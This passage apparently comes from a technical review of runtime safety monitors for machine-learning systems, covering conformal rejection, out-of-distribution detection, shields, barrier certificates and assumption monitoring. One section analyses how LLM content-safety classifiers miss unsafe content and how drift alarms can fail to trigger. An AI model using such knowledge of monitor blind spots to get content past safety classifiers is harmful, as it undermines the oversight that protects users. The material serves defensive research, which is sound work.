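Next, they compute a conformal p-value for each of the two possible labels. If the network gives a label the probability $q$, that label's non-conformity score is $1-q$, so a high score means a poor fit. The p-value is roughly the share of calibration states whose true labels fit at least as badly. Two measures follow from the pair:

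$$\text{credibility}=p_{\text{predicted}},\qquad \text{confidence}=1-p_{\text{other}}.$$

Suppose the network gives "safe" a probability of 0.97, so that "safe" has a score of 0.03 and "unsafe" a score of 0.97. If 10% of calibration states score 0.03 or more, credibility is 0.10. If 0.2% score 0.97 or more, confidence is 0.998. "Unsafe" is then very implausible, but "safe" also fits worse than usual, because the network's probability for its predicted label is normally well above 0.97. Low confidence would mean that the other label is plausible too.

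A second classifier learns from examples how low confidence or credibility must be to justify a rejection, since the right cutoffs aren't obvious. To get these examples, the researchers reuse the calibration states, leaving out each state's own score when they compute its p-values. They label each state's pair of confidence and credibility by whether the network was wrong, then train a support vector classifier, which draws a curved boundary between the correct and incorrect verdicts.

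Errors are so rare that a rejection rule trained in the ordinary way could do well by never rejecting anything. The researchers therefore weight the two kinds of mistake differently. If $q$ calibration states include $n_e$ errors, the penalty is $r_e q/2n_e$ for accepting an error and $q/2r_e(q-n_e)$ for rejecting a correct verdict. The developer can raise $r_e$ to make the rule stricter. With 27 errors among 6,000 states and $r_e=1$, the penalty for accepting an error is about 220 times the penalty for rejecting a correct verdict. The developer can also train the rule to look only for misses.

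Bortolussi and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 new states from each of six simulated systems. These are averages over five runs, and the last column follows from the others:

| System | Variables | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts caught | All verdicts rejected | Correct verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 45 | 100% | 5.37% | about 490 |
| Artificial pancreas | 6 | 36 | 100% | 4.97% | about 460 |
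| Cruise controller | 4 | 12 | 100% | 3.63% | about 350 |
| Three water tanks | 3 | 19 | 100% | 4.40% | about 420 |
| Helicopter | 29 | 57 | 97.2% | 6.12% | about 560 |
| Spiking neuron | 2 | 21 | 100% | 3.95% | about 370 |

For the pendulum, the rule caught all 45 errors by rejecting 537 verdicts, of which only 8% were wrong. For the cruise controller, 3% of the rejected verdicts were wrong. A rejected verdict therefore needs checking, but the rejection is weak evidence that the opposite verdict is right.

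On the helicopter, one or two wrong verdicts per run were accepted. But only about one in 5,900 accepted verdicts was wrong, compared with one in 175 of all verdicts.

The perfect scores are based on few errors. A rule that missed a fifth of errors would still catch all twelve of the cruise controller's errors about 7% of the time. The five runs add some evidence, but they aren't five independent tests, because the network was retrained on different splits of the same data. The rejection rates also depend on how the researchers sampled the states, and would probably be far above 5% for a system that often operates close to the safety boundary.

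With two labels, both p-values depend only on the network's output for that state, apart from a random tie-break. Confidence and credibility therefore can't separate a right verdict from a wrong one if the network gives both the same output. An accurate network's outputs cluster near 0 and 1, and p-values spread them out by rank, which probably makes it easier to learn a good cut-off. Unlike these p-values, the trust score adds information about where the state lies.

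### Retraining on rejected states

The rejected states also show where the network needs more training. Bortolussi and colleagues drew a large pool of unlabelled states and had the oracle label only those that the rule rejected. They divided these states between the training and calibration sets, then retrained both classifiers.

Unstable credibility values complicated this step. When a network is very accurate, most calibration scores are close to zero, so a tiny change in its output can change a state's credibility a lot. Two networks trained on the same data gave noticeably different credibilities to the same states. The researchers therefore ran a preliminary round in which they added rejected states only to the calibration set. This produced a steadier rule, which they used to choose the states for retraining.

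In a single run on each system, one round of retraining with added doubtful states raised average accuracy from 99.68% to 99.82%. Rejection rates fell from 3.46–6.75% to 0.51–4.52%. The rule still caught every error on every system except the helicopter. Adding the same number of randomly chosen states did little, so the gain came from choosing doubtful ones.

The enlarged calibration set contains a higher proportion of doubtful states than the system will meet in use. The new p-values therefore no longer have the usual conformal guarantee for ordinary states, although they can still work well as a measure of doubt. A developer who also wants a bound on the miss rate should calibrate that bound on a separate, untouched sample.

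### The Bayesian versions

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Bortolussi and colleagues drew 100 sets of weights and obtained a prediction for each state from every set. They used the mean and variance of these predictions in place of credibility and confidence. The variance is high when the sampled networks disagree. A Gaussian process classifier, also Bayesian, learned which combinations of mean and variance to reject.

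Exact calculation of the weight distribution is infeasible, so they tried two approximations. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores possible weights step by step. Averaged over the six systems, the results before retraining were:

| Version | Accuracy | Errors caught | Verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.68% | 99.5% | about 5% |
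| Variational inference | 98.95% | 86.2% | 5.2% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.27% | 95.3% | 9.9% |

The Bayesian versions were also slower and much harder to tune. On the water tanks, retraining the Monte Carlo version on randomly chosen extra states cut the share of errors caught from 96.8% to 52.6%, until the researchers adjusted its settings for the new data. Bortolussi and colleagues still expect the Bayesian approach to do better with noisy or incomplete observations, which these six tests didn't include. When Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti later adapted neural predictive monitoring to partly observed systems, they nevertheless kept the conformal method for rejecting verdicts.

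### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong verdicts

Bortolussi and colleagues informally describe credibility as how likely a state is to come from the same distribution as the training data. But they calculate it from the network's output, so a completely unfamiliar state can have high credibility if the network labels it with great certainty. A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs solves a different problem from picking out unreliable verdicts.

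Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish two properties that researchers often treat as one. An input is out-of-distribution if it doesn't come from the distribution that produced the training data. It is out-of-model-scope if this particular model gets it wrong. For a model $f$ and correct labels $\Omega$, the scope is

$$D_f=\{x: f(x)=\Omega(x)\}.$$

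A model can classify unfamiliar inputs correctly and familiar ones incorrectly. Guérin and colleagues describe a network that correctly labels 93.7% of ordinary test photographs, 80.4% of moderately brightened ones and 37.9% of the most strongly brightened ones. It is not obvious how much brightening makes a photograph out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected all the moderately brightened photographs would discard about four correct labels for every error it prevented.

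The researchers simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs to see how much it would help. They mixed ordinary test images with images from new classes, images of altered quality, or images that an attacker had modified, and the simulated detector used their record of which images they had added. With new classes, which should be the easiest case, it caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median experiment, because the rest were mistakes on ordinary images. It did worse on the other two kinds.

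The 93% also depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose the classifier makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images, and a tester adds 10,000 images from new classes, all of which it gets wrong. The perfect detector, which flags only the new-class images, then catches 94% of all errors. If the tester adds only 100 new-class images, it catches 14%. Where unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors are likely to be on familiar ones.

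Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging detectors by the errors they catch, and they found that this changed which of six existing detectors looked best. They also suggest fitting detectors only to the training data that the model classifies correctly. Many detectors learn what is normal from all of the training data, including cases that the model still gets wrong. One such detector draws boxes around the network's internal representations of the training images, and a few misclassified outliers can make those boxes much larger. Removing the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

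### Choosing the cut-off before knowing the threat

Most of these detectors produce a score, so someone has to choose a cut-off. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much that choice depends on knowing what will go wrong. They applied four kinds of detector to two networks on each of three image datasets and exposed each combination to nine threats, including new classes, blurring and adversarial attacks.

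Cut-offs worked best when the researchers chose them using ordinary images and examples of the threat that the detector would later face. When examples of that threat were missing, adding examples of the eight other threats didn't make up for it. Cut-offs based on ordinary images alone had a higher geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted than cut-offs that also used the other threats. There was no significant difference in the F1 score, another common measure.

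The likely reason is that unrelated threats produce very different scores. Some threats make images look strange but leave the network's answers correct, while others cause errors on images that look nearly normal. A single cut-off chosen as a compromise can therefore be wrong for both kinds.

Many published results look optimistic because a developer who tunes a detector on the threat used in the test has information that an operator facing a new threat would lack. The measure used to set the cut-off also matters. When Dang and colleagues first optimised the F1 score without balancing the data, 116 of 864 cut-offs rejected every image in the test.

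### Two meanings of "model scope" in aircraft landing

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas for vision-based landing in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They arrange three monitors in series around a network that finds the runway in a camera image. The first checks whether the aircraft is flying within the conditions the system was designed for, such as a roll angle of no more than ten degrees. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy with those of the training images and rejects extreme values. The third checks the runway detector's internal features for signs that the current detection is wrong.

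Each monitor covers problems that the others miss. Fog or sensor noise doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position, so the monitor that checks flying conditions can't detect it. The runway detector can also fail on an ordinary-looking image, which only the final monitor is meant to catch. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 images in their standard training set met the design conditions, and they removed the rest.

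The term "out-of-model-scope" already has a different meaning in the same field. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use it for images in which a network detects too few features relevant to its task, such as runway edges. They split the network's internal activity into 512 components. They treated the components that behaved similarly across four sources of images as content, and the rest as style, such as haze or colour. Their detector uses 34 of the 512 components and reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset.

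Here, "in scope" means the network has found the right kind of evidence. It may still place the runway's corners inaccurately, and Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can throw off the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. Anyone comparing detectors of "out-of-model-scope" inputs needs to check whether the researchers counted actual errors.

### Separate error estimates for "safe" and "unsafe"

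For classifiers that screen language models, the most direct approach is to estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) does this for a deployer whose written policy differs from the rules an off-the-shelf classifier learned in training. A verdict is wrong here if it conflicts with the deployer's policy.

One method reads the classifier's internal state, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, as it reaches its verdict. A logistic regression probe turns these numbers into a score, and a calibration step turns the score into a probability that the verdict is right. If the probability is below one half, the method reverses the verdict. A more cautious operator could use the same estimate to send the case for review instead.

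The method is named for using one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. A wrong "safe" verdict means the classifier missed harmful content, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. Signs of harmful content therefore make a "safe" verdict less trustworthy and an "unsafe" verdict more trustworthy. A single linear probe can't suit both kinds of verdict because it gives each sign one fixed weight.

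Sandoval and Topcu also show why a shared calibration can go wrong. Among cases with the same score, let $w$ be the share with "safe" verdicts, and let $q_s$ and $q_u$ be the shares of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts that are right. The best shared estimate is the average

$$m=w\,q_s+(1-w)\,q_u,$$

so for "unsafe" verdicts it is off by $w(q_s-q_u)$. Suppose 90% of the cases have "safe" verdicts, of which 95% are right, while only 40% of the "unsafe" ones are right. The shared estimate is 89.5% for all of them. That is nearly correct for "safe" verdicts, but it is 49.5 points too high for "unsafe" ones, and the method would keep verdicts that it ought to reverse.

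In practice, separate probes accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and separate calibration added almost nothing. The researchers tested three classifiers on two datasets of prompts and replies, ten times each with different divisions of the data. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared one in all 60 comparisons. The next table gives the share of missed unsafe content that each version recovered, and how the version with separate probes changed the classifier's other results:

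| Classifier and dataset | Recovered, shared probe | Recovered, separate probes | Safe content blocked | Agreement with policy judge | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 66% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% | 86.4% → 92.6% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 24% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% | 90.6% → 93.2% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 63% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
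| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 26% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% | 92.3% → 94.3% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 19% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% | 93.2% → 94.5% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 17% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% | 89.8% → 93.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

The method recovered 29% to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had passed. These figures don't subtract the harmful content that the method released by reversing correct "unsafe" verdicts, but the agreement columns do count those errors. For Beaver, the method also blocked markedly more safe content.

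The experiments also show that a classifier's own score is of little use for finding its misses. When Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only that score, the share of misses recovered for Llama-Guard-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 70% to 22%. Many of the misses were "safe" verdicts given with high confidence. Deployers who can use a classifier only through an outside company's interface would normally get just the score, so they can use the full method only with a classifier they run themselves.

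One test added a policy rule that agreeing to help with a harmful request is a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver had not been trained on this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their detection rate was about 12 points lower for these violations than for the kinds they were trained on. The probes reduced the gap to less than 2 points, apparently because the classifiers' internal states already held relevant information that their verdicts didn't reflect.

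### The judge behind the labels

A language model, GPT-5-Nano, labelled the examples by applying the written policy. The probes were trained on these labels, and the main results measure the probes' agreement with them. Fitting and calibrating the probes for the smaller dataset took more than 9,000 labelled examples, so the method is more practical if the labelling model is cheap to run.

The judge agreed with the datasets' human labels on about 92% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% of WildGuardMix. If the probes copied the judge perfectly, the corrected verdicts would match the human labels at those rates. In five of the six cases, agreement moved towards the judge's level. This helped classifiers that started below that level, but the two that started above it on WildGuardMix agreed less with the human labels after correction, and WildGuard's agreement fell by about three points.

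Some of that loss may be legitimate, because the human annotators weren't applying the deployer's policy and WildGuard had trained on part of this dataset, which probably inflated its starting figure. Still, if a classifier already agrees with careful human reviewers more often than the judge does, its operator should be reluctant to let this method overrule it. Operators can check which of the two agrees more often by relabelling a random sample by hand.

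### Alarms and repairs

The probability estimates can also show that the verdicts as a group have become less reliable. Sandoval and Topcu count how often the estimated chance of being right falls below 0.5 and below 0.95, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. A running total rises when such cases are more frequent than in normal traffic and falls when they aren't. An alarm goes off when a total passes its threshold, and the method needs no new labels until then.

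The researchers tested this on WildGuardMix with Llama-Guard-3. They took ten of the dataset's harm categories that were absent from the probes' training data and mixed each one into normal traffic, gradually raising its share from zero to 30% of all items. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of incoming items and about 420 items from it had already come through.

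The alarm also sounded in 14 of 90 runs with no new category. A simpler monitor, which compared the distribution of the classifier's ordinary scores with their usual distribution, also detected all 100 introductions. It was slightly slower, at 13.4% of arrivals, but raised no false alarms. The probes therefore offer no clear advantage as an alarm, but the deployer can retrain them afterwards without changing the classifier.

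After an alarm, the deployer labels 300 recent items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. The repair passes if, compared with before the change, the share of unsafe content caught falls by no more than five percentage points and the share of safe content blocked rises by no more than five. If it fails, the deployer can label more items, up to 1,200 plus the 300 for testing. A repair passed in 79 of 100 cases, usually at the first attempt.

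These repairs did not always improve detection of unsafe content. The refitted probes caught more of it than the old ones in 44 of the 79 cases, the same amount in 27 and less in 8. In many cases the old probes were probably still good enough, and the audit mainly confirmed that.

The test sample was also too small to settle close cases. In one case where no refit had passed, even with 3,720 labels, Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier itself. The retrained classifier caught more unsafe content, but in four of five attempts it blocked too much safe content until they refitted the probes as well. On a larger test set, the original classifier with refitted probes also passed. It had failed earlier because the smaller test had so few unsafe items that each one moved the result by about two points.

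The researchers also introduced several categories one after another. After each successful repair, they added the latest category to the definition of normal traffic. Two of the five sequences ended with a new category that never set off the alarm. By then, harmful categories from earlier rounds made up 43% and 54% of "normal" traffic, and the new one didn't raise the counts enough to trigger it. Without an alarm there was no audit, and so no labels to show how many of the new items the monitor was missing.

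## Use a model of the system to verify the monitor

The methods so far estimate a monitor's errors from labelled cases. If engineers have a mathematical model of how the monitored system behaves, they can sometimes prove that a verdict is right. They can compute the verdicts directly from the model, or train a network and then check it against the model. If they have no model, they can learn one from data and track its uncertainty. These proofs hold for the real system only if the model describes it correctly.

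### Computing a shield from a model

A shield blocks any action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. Engineers calculate it from a model of the system instead of training it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the calculation using the example of a delivery drone that flies over a grid in gusty wind.

A smaller version of that example shows the steps. The drone can move one cell north or east, and the wind may turn either move into a diagonal move northeast. Columns 1 to 5 run from west to east, and rows A to C from south to north. A building occupies cells 5A and 5B, and a drone that reaches row C has passed it.

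The algorithm keeps a set $D$ of dangerous cells, which at first contains only the building. It adds every cell where each available move could end in $D$, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add:

$$D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{s:\ \text{every action in } s \text{ has a possible outcome in } D_k\}.$$

| Cell | Moving north may lead to | Moving east may lead to | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
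| 4A | 4B or 5B | 5A or 5B | none |
| 4B | 4C or 5C | 5B or 5C | north |
| 3A | 3B or 4B | 4A or 4B | north |
| 3B | 3C or 4C | 4B or 4C | both |

The first pass adds 4A to the dangerous cells, because both moves from there could hit the building, and the second pass adds nothing. The shield then forbids any move that could end in a dangerous cell. It forbids going east from 3A, even though that move can't hit the building, because the drone could end up in 4A with no safe move left.

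Within the model, these verdicts are correct for every possible gust. But guarding against every gust can be too cautious, so a probabilistic shield allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$, assuming the safest choices afterwards. Suppose the wind diverts 5% of moves. Going east from 3A then has a risk of 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, because the drone has a 95% chance of landing in 4A, where its safest move is to go north, with a 5% chance of being blown into an unsafe state. The shield would allow the move east with a limit of 5% but not with a limit of 3%. The limit applies to each decision separately, so a drone that keeps taking permitted risks can have a total risk above 5% over a whole flight.

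The article's simulation shows that a strict risk limit can reduce performance. With a limit of zero, the drone had to fly around a building. With limits of 3% and 5%, it could pass between the buildings, and its learning controller improved faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or with no shield.

The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Current methods can handle billions of states, partly by leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination.

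The designer has to supply a formal definition of "unsafe" and a model that includes everything that could happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield for systems whose exact state is hidden. The shield tracks every state the system might be in, and allows an action only if the system can stay safe whichever of them is the true one. The designer must list every possible transition but doesn't need to know the probabilities. Listing transitions that never happen makes the shield more restrictive, but the shield will still keep the system out of unsafe states. Leaving out a real transition can void the safety guarantee.

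For example, suppose a strong gust can push a drone two columns east as it moves north. A drone going north from 3A could then hit the building at 5B, even though the shield allows that move. If the model included these gusts, 3A would also be a dangerous cell, and the drone would have to turn north by column 2.

### Barrier certificates

Dividing a physical system's continuous variables into a grid soon becomes impractical as their number grows. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) puts the limit for its type of problem at about five variables. An alternative is to look for a barrier certificate, a single function that proves the system safe.

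Let $X_0$ be the set of starting states, $X_u$ the set of unsafe states and $f(x)$ the state that follows $x$. A function $B$ is a barrier certificate if

$$B(x)\le 0 \ \text{ on } X_0,\qquad B(x)>0 \ \text{ on } X_u,\qquad B(x)\le 0\ \Rightarrow\ B(f(x))\le 0.$$

The system starts at or below zero and no step can take it above zero, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This holds for all future time, whereas the reachability question used earlier to define "unsafe" covered only a limited period.

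The braking car has a simple certificate. With speed $v$, distance $d$ to the wall and brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, let $B=v^2/16-d$, the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. Under full braking both distances shrink by the same amount, so $B$ stays constant until the car stops. A car that hits the wall while moving has $d=0$ and a positive $B$. At 20 metres per second, $B$ is −5 when the car is 30 metres from the wall and +5 when it is 20 metres away. A monitor can use $B$ as its score and call the car "safe" whenever $B$ is zero or less.

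This certificate assumes that the car is already braking. A control barrier function covers a system that can still choose what to do. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use the opposite sign, so that $B\ge 0$ means safe. If the state changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$ under control $u$, every state with $B(x)\ge 0$ must lie outside the unsafe set and satisfy

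$$\max_u\ \nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(B(x))\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes under the best available control. $B$ may fall while it is well above zero, but at zero some control must be able to stop it falling. This proves that a safe control exists, not that the monitored system will choose it, so the fallback has to be able to apply it.

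### Searching a learned certificate for misses

Few systems have a certificate as simple as the car's, so developers often train a neural network to serve as one. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers train the network to meet the conditions at sampled states and a verifier then checks that the conditions hold across the whole state space.

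The second step makes this a proof. Phan and colleagues also searched systematically for states that their classifier wrongly called safe, and used those states to make the classifier more conservative. But such a search can't rule out more errors of this kind.

Vertovec and colleagues' verifier divides the state space into small regions (triangles, if there are two variables). For each region, it calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the system's motion. There are then four possibilities:

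- If the upper bound on $B$ is negative, the network calls the whole region unsafe, so it contains no misses.
- If the region lies outside the unsafe set and the lower bound on the left side of the inequality is at least zero, the verifier has proved the condition there.
- If the bounds show that a condition fails somewhere in the region, the verifier has found a possible miss and the certificate is invalid.
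- If the bounds are too loose to decide, for example because the left side could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.4, the verifier splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

Most of the splitting happens where $B$ or the left side of the inequality is close to zero. A state that violates the inequality may still be safe, since the network may have learned a poor certificate there. Developers can add such states to the training data and repeat the process.

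On one benchmark, the verifier proved a network with two layers of 64 neurons valid in 1.7 seconds, using 1,432 regions. The solver dReal, which Bortolussi and colleagues used to label states, took 635 seconds on the same network. The verifier took 145 seconds on a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, and dReal ran out of time. The hardest case took the verifier 36 minutes and more than three million regions, although the network was one of the smaller ones. Verification time can therefore depend more on the structure of the problem than on the size of the network.

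Verification with linear bounds can also take a long time to confirm a valid certificate. For networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds if and only if the certificate is valid.

Monitors can be verified for much larger systems if those systems have a helpful structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study monotone systems, in which raising any variable never lowers any variable at the next step. Road traffic often behaves this way, since adding cars to one stretch doesn't reduce the number on another stretch later. They also require that if a state is unsafe, every higher state is unsafe too.

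The certificate can then also be monotone, and the verifier needs to check only two corners of each box of states. Let $\underline{x}$ be the lowest corner and $\bar{x}$ the highest. If some state $x$ in the box has $B(x)\le 0$, then $B(\underline{x})\le 0$ too, and the next state satisfies $B(f(x))\le B(f(\bar{x}))$. So whenever $B(\underline{x})\le 0$, checking that $B(f(\bar{x}))\le 0$ is enough.

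This allowed Alavi and colleagues to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables in 13 minutes, using 13,666 simulator calls. The two methods they compared it with either failed to finish in 12 hours or ran out of memory. They didn't need the system's equations, but they had to know that it was monotone, which no finite number of simulator calls can establish. Many safety rules don't fit the method either. For example, an aircraft that must stay between two altitudes is unsafe if it is too low, and becomes safe as it climbs. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, though the larger system may allow behaviour the real one can't produce, which would make the certificate more cautious.

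If training or verification fails, the system may still be safe, but the developer has no proof. A certificate that passes verification may cover only part of the safe region.

### Sampling the states that a network calls safe

Lin and Bansal accept less than complete proof so that their method can handle many variables. They study networks trained with DeepReach, a tool that estimates how close a system will come to failure from each starting state under the best possible control. Their main example, three vehicles that must avoid each other, takes nine variables to describe.

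They treat all states that the network scores above some cut-off as a proposed safe set. They draw $N$ random states from this set, simulate the learned controller from each one, and count the number $k$ that end in a collision. They then use $N$ and $k$ to calculate an upper limit on the unsafe share of the set, in the same way as the upper end of the exact interval for auto mode's miss rate. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a collision, which gives an upper limit of 0.021% with 90% confidence. The limit rises to only 0.026% if the chance that it is wrong must be as small as $10^{-16}$.

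A developer can choose between a larger set and a stronger guarantee. With a stricter cut-off, none of the samples collided and the limit was 0.001%, but accepting the 0.026% limit made the certified set 45% larger. Lin and Bansal also tried the method on a rocket that must land while avoiding no-go zones. At a limit of 0.01%, they couldn't certify any of the network's safe set until they retrained the network on the simulated results of its own controller.

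The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of variables. The limit applies to the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong, so it needs no base rate. Like the conformal bound, it is an average over the sampled states, so the error rate can be higher in some of them. Lin and Bansal suspect that safety is harder to model when one vehicle is between the other two. The method doesn't account for worst-case disturbances, which the certificates of Alavi and colleagues can include.

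### Learning a model with intervals

The methods above need equations, a list of transitions or a simulator that developers trust. If the system is partly random and its state is hidden, *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* proposes learning a hidden Markov model. This consists of a finite set of states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each observation in each state. In the interval version, each probability of moving between states is a range instead of a single number. The monitor considers every model $H$ that fits the ranges and reports the highest risk that any of them gives for the observations $\tau$:

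$$M(\tau)=\max_{H} R_H(\tau).$$

Suppose an aircraft is about to land, and the chance that a ground vehicle has entered the runway is between 10% and 30%. The camera reports a vehicle in 90% of cases where there is one and in 20% of cases where there isn't. If the camera reports a vehicle, Bayes' rule gives a 33% chance that it is there when starting from 10%, and 66% when starting from 30%. The cautious monitor reports 66%. A monitor that started from the midpoint of 20% would report 53%, and wouldn't raise an alarm if the threshold were 60%.

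The ranges start out nearly as wide as possible and shrink as data arrives. If a range rests on the equivalent of $n$ earlier observations, and the system moves from one state to another in $k$ of $N$ new visits, each end of the range moves from $I$ to

$$\frac{nI+k}{n+N},$$

as long as the new data fit the existing ranges. With $n=10$, a range of 1% to 99% becomes 18% to 27% after 20 moves in 100 visits. The learning procedure then collects more data wherever the highest and lowest risk estimates are still far apart.

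The paper proves that if the true probabilities lie inside the ranges, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor would. It also proves that the ranges converge on the true probabilities as the amount of data grows without limit. Neither result guarantees that the ranges contain the true probabilities after a limited amount of data. An exact 95% confidence interval for 20 moves in 100 visits runs from 13% to 29%, so the range of 18% to 27% could easily miss the true value.

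In the experiments, the monitors were still usually cautious. On a benchmark in which one robot watches another, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval model overestimated it almost every time. The interval model's false alarm rate was generally close to the ideal monitor's.

The designer has to supply the correct states and the possible transitions between them, and the convergence proof no longer applies if the states are wrong. When the researchers hid some variables of a snakes-and-ladders game from the learner, the interval monitor underestimated some risks too. The method also handles far fewer states than shields do. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every method tested gave estimates far from the ideal ones, and a model with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours. On a smaller model, each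 risk estimate took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for a model that used single probabilities instead of intervals.

### When the model is wrong

On a wet road, the car's brakes might slow it by only 5 metres per second every second, so it would need 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 30 metres from the wall, the certificate still gives the verdict "safe", but the car will hit the wall at 10 metres per second. The verdict is wrong because the certificate's assumption about the brakes is false, even though its mathematics is correct.

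*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating, while the system runs, the probability that the assumptions behind a proof still hold. Its example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline with a neural network controller. A proof that the vehicle will neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle might not hold if murky water degrades the sonar images or a strong current changes how the vehicle responds.

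They list six assumptions. The vehicle must be in a state that the proof covers, it must move as the model predicts, and its estimates of the pipeline's position must be accurate enough. The other three concern the obstacle detector, which must measure distances accurately, miss no obstacles, and report none that aren't there. The proof doesn't always need all six, and leaving out the irrelevant ones prevents needless alarms. When the detector reports no obstacle, the only one of the last three that matters is that it hasn't missed one. When it reports an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and the measured distance accurate. (The formula printed in the paper swaps missed and false detections, but the explanation beside it is clear.)

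The proof guarantees safety if all the relevant assumptions hold, but the system may still be safe if one fails. An accurate estimate of the probability that they all hold is therefore a lower bound on the probability of safety.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2022), the same group tested this on two simulated systems, each with two assumptions. One was that the system's state (and, for the first system, its sensor noise) lay in the region covered by the proof. The other was that recent observations fitted the model of the system's motion. Each assumption had its own monitor, which estimated the probability that the assumption held. The researchers calibrated these estimates on past runs.

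They then compared several ways of combining the two estimates, the simplest of which is to multiply them. If each assumption has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that both hold is 64%. If they always fail together, for instance because murky water causes both failures, the true figure is 80% and the product is too low. If they never fail together, the true figure is 60% and the product is slightly too high. A weighted average can be much less accurate. If one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly doesn't, equal weights give 50%, although the proof doesn't apply.

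The first system was a weak car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill within 110 steps, and the second was the underwater vehicle, whose fin sometimes got stuck. The table shows how well each estimate predicted whether the system would stay safe (or, for the car, reach the top in time). The overstatement is the largest gap, across ten groups of predictions, between the average estimate and the share of cases that were actually safe:

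| Estimate | Car: AUROC | Car: overstatement | Vehicle: AUROC | Vehicle: overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State assumption alone | 0.70 | 46 points | 0.80 | 32 points |
| Motion assumption alone | 0.67 | 44 points | 0.66 | 32 points |
| Product | 0.78 | 18 points | 0.82 | 18 points |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 47 points | 0.81 | 42 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | none | 0.83 | 14 points |
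| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 57 points | 0.92 | 22 points |

Every combination ranked the cases better than either monitor alone. This worked partly because the systems were rarely safe when the assumptions failed. The car was then safe only 18% of the time and the vehicle only 6%. A proof with unnecessarily strict assumptions would produce many more false alarms. The two most accurate combinations for the vehicle, logistic regression and the Bayesian one, also needed data from running both monitors together.

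An overstatement of 18 points is serious for a safety system. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to remove it by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. This worked for the product on the vehicle but made little difference on the car, where one monitor's highest estimates became even more overconfident. They suggest using such estimates as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety. The vehicle results also come from only 194 runs, and the mathematical guarantees for the combined estimates apply only to two assumptions that are independent in a particular sense.

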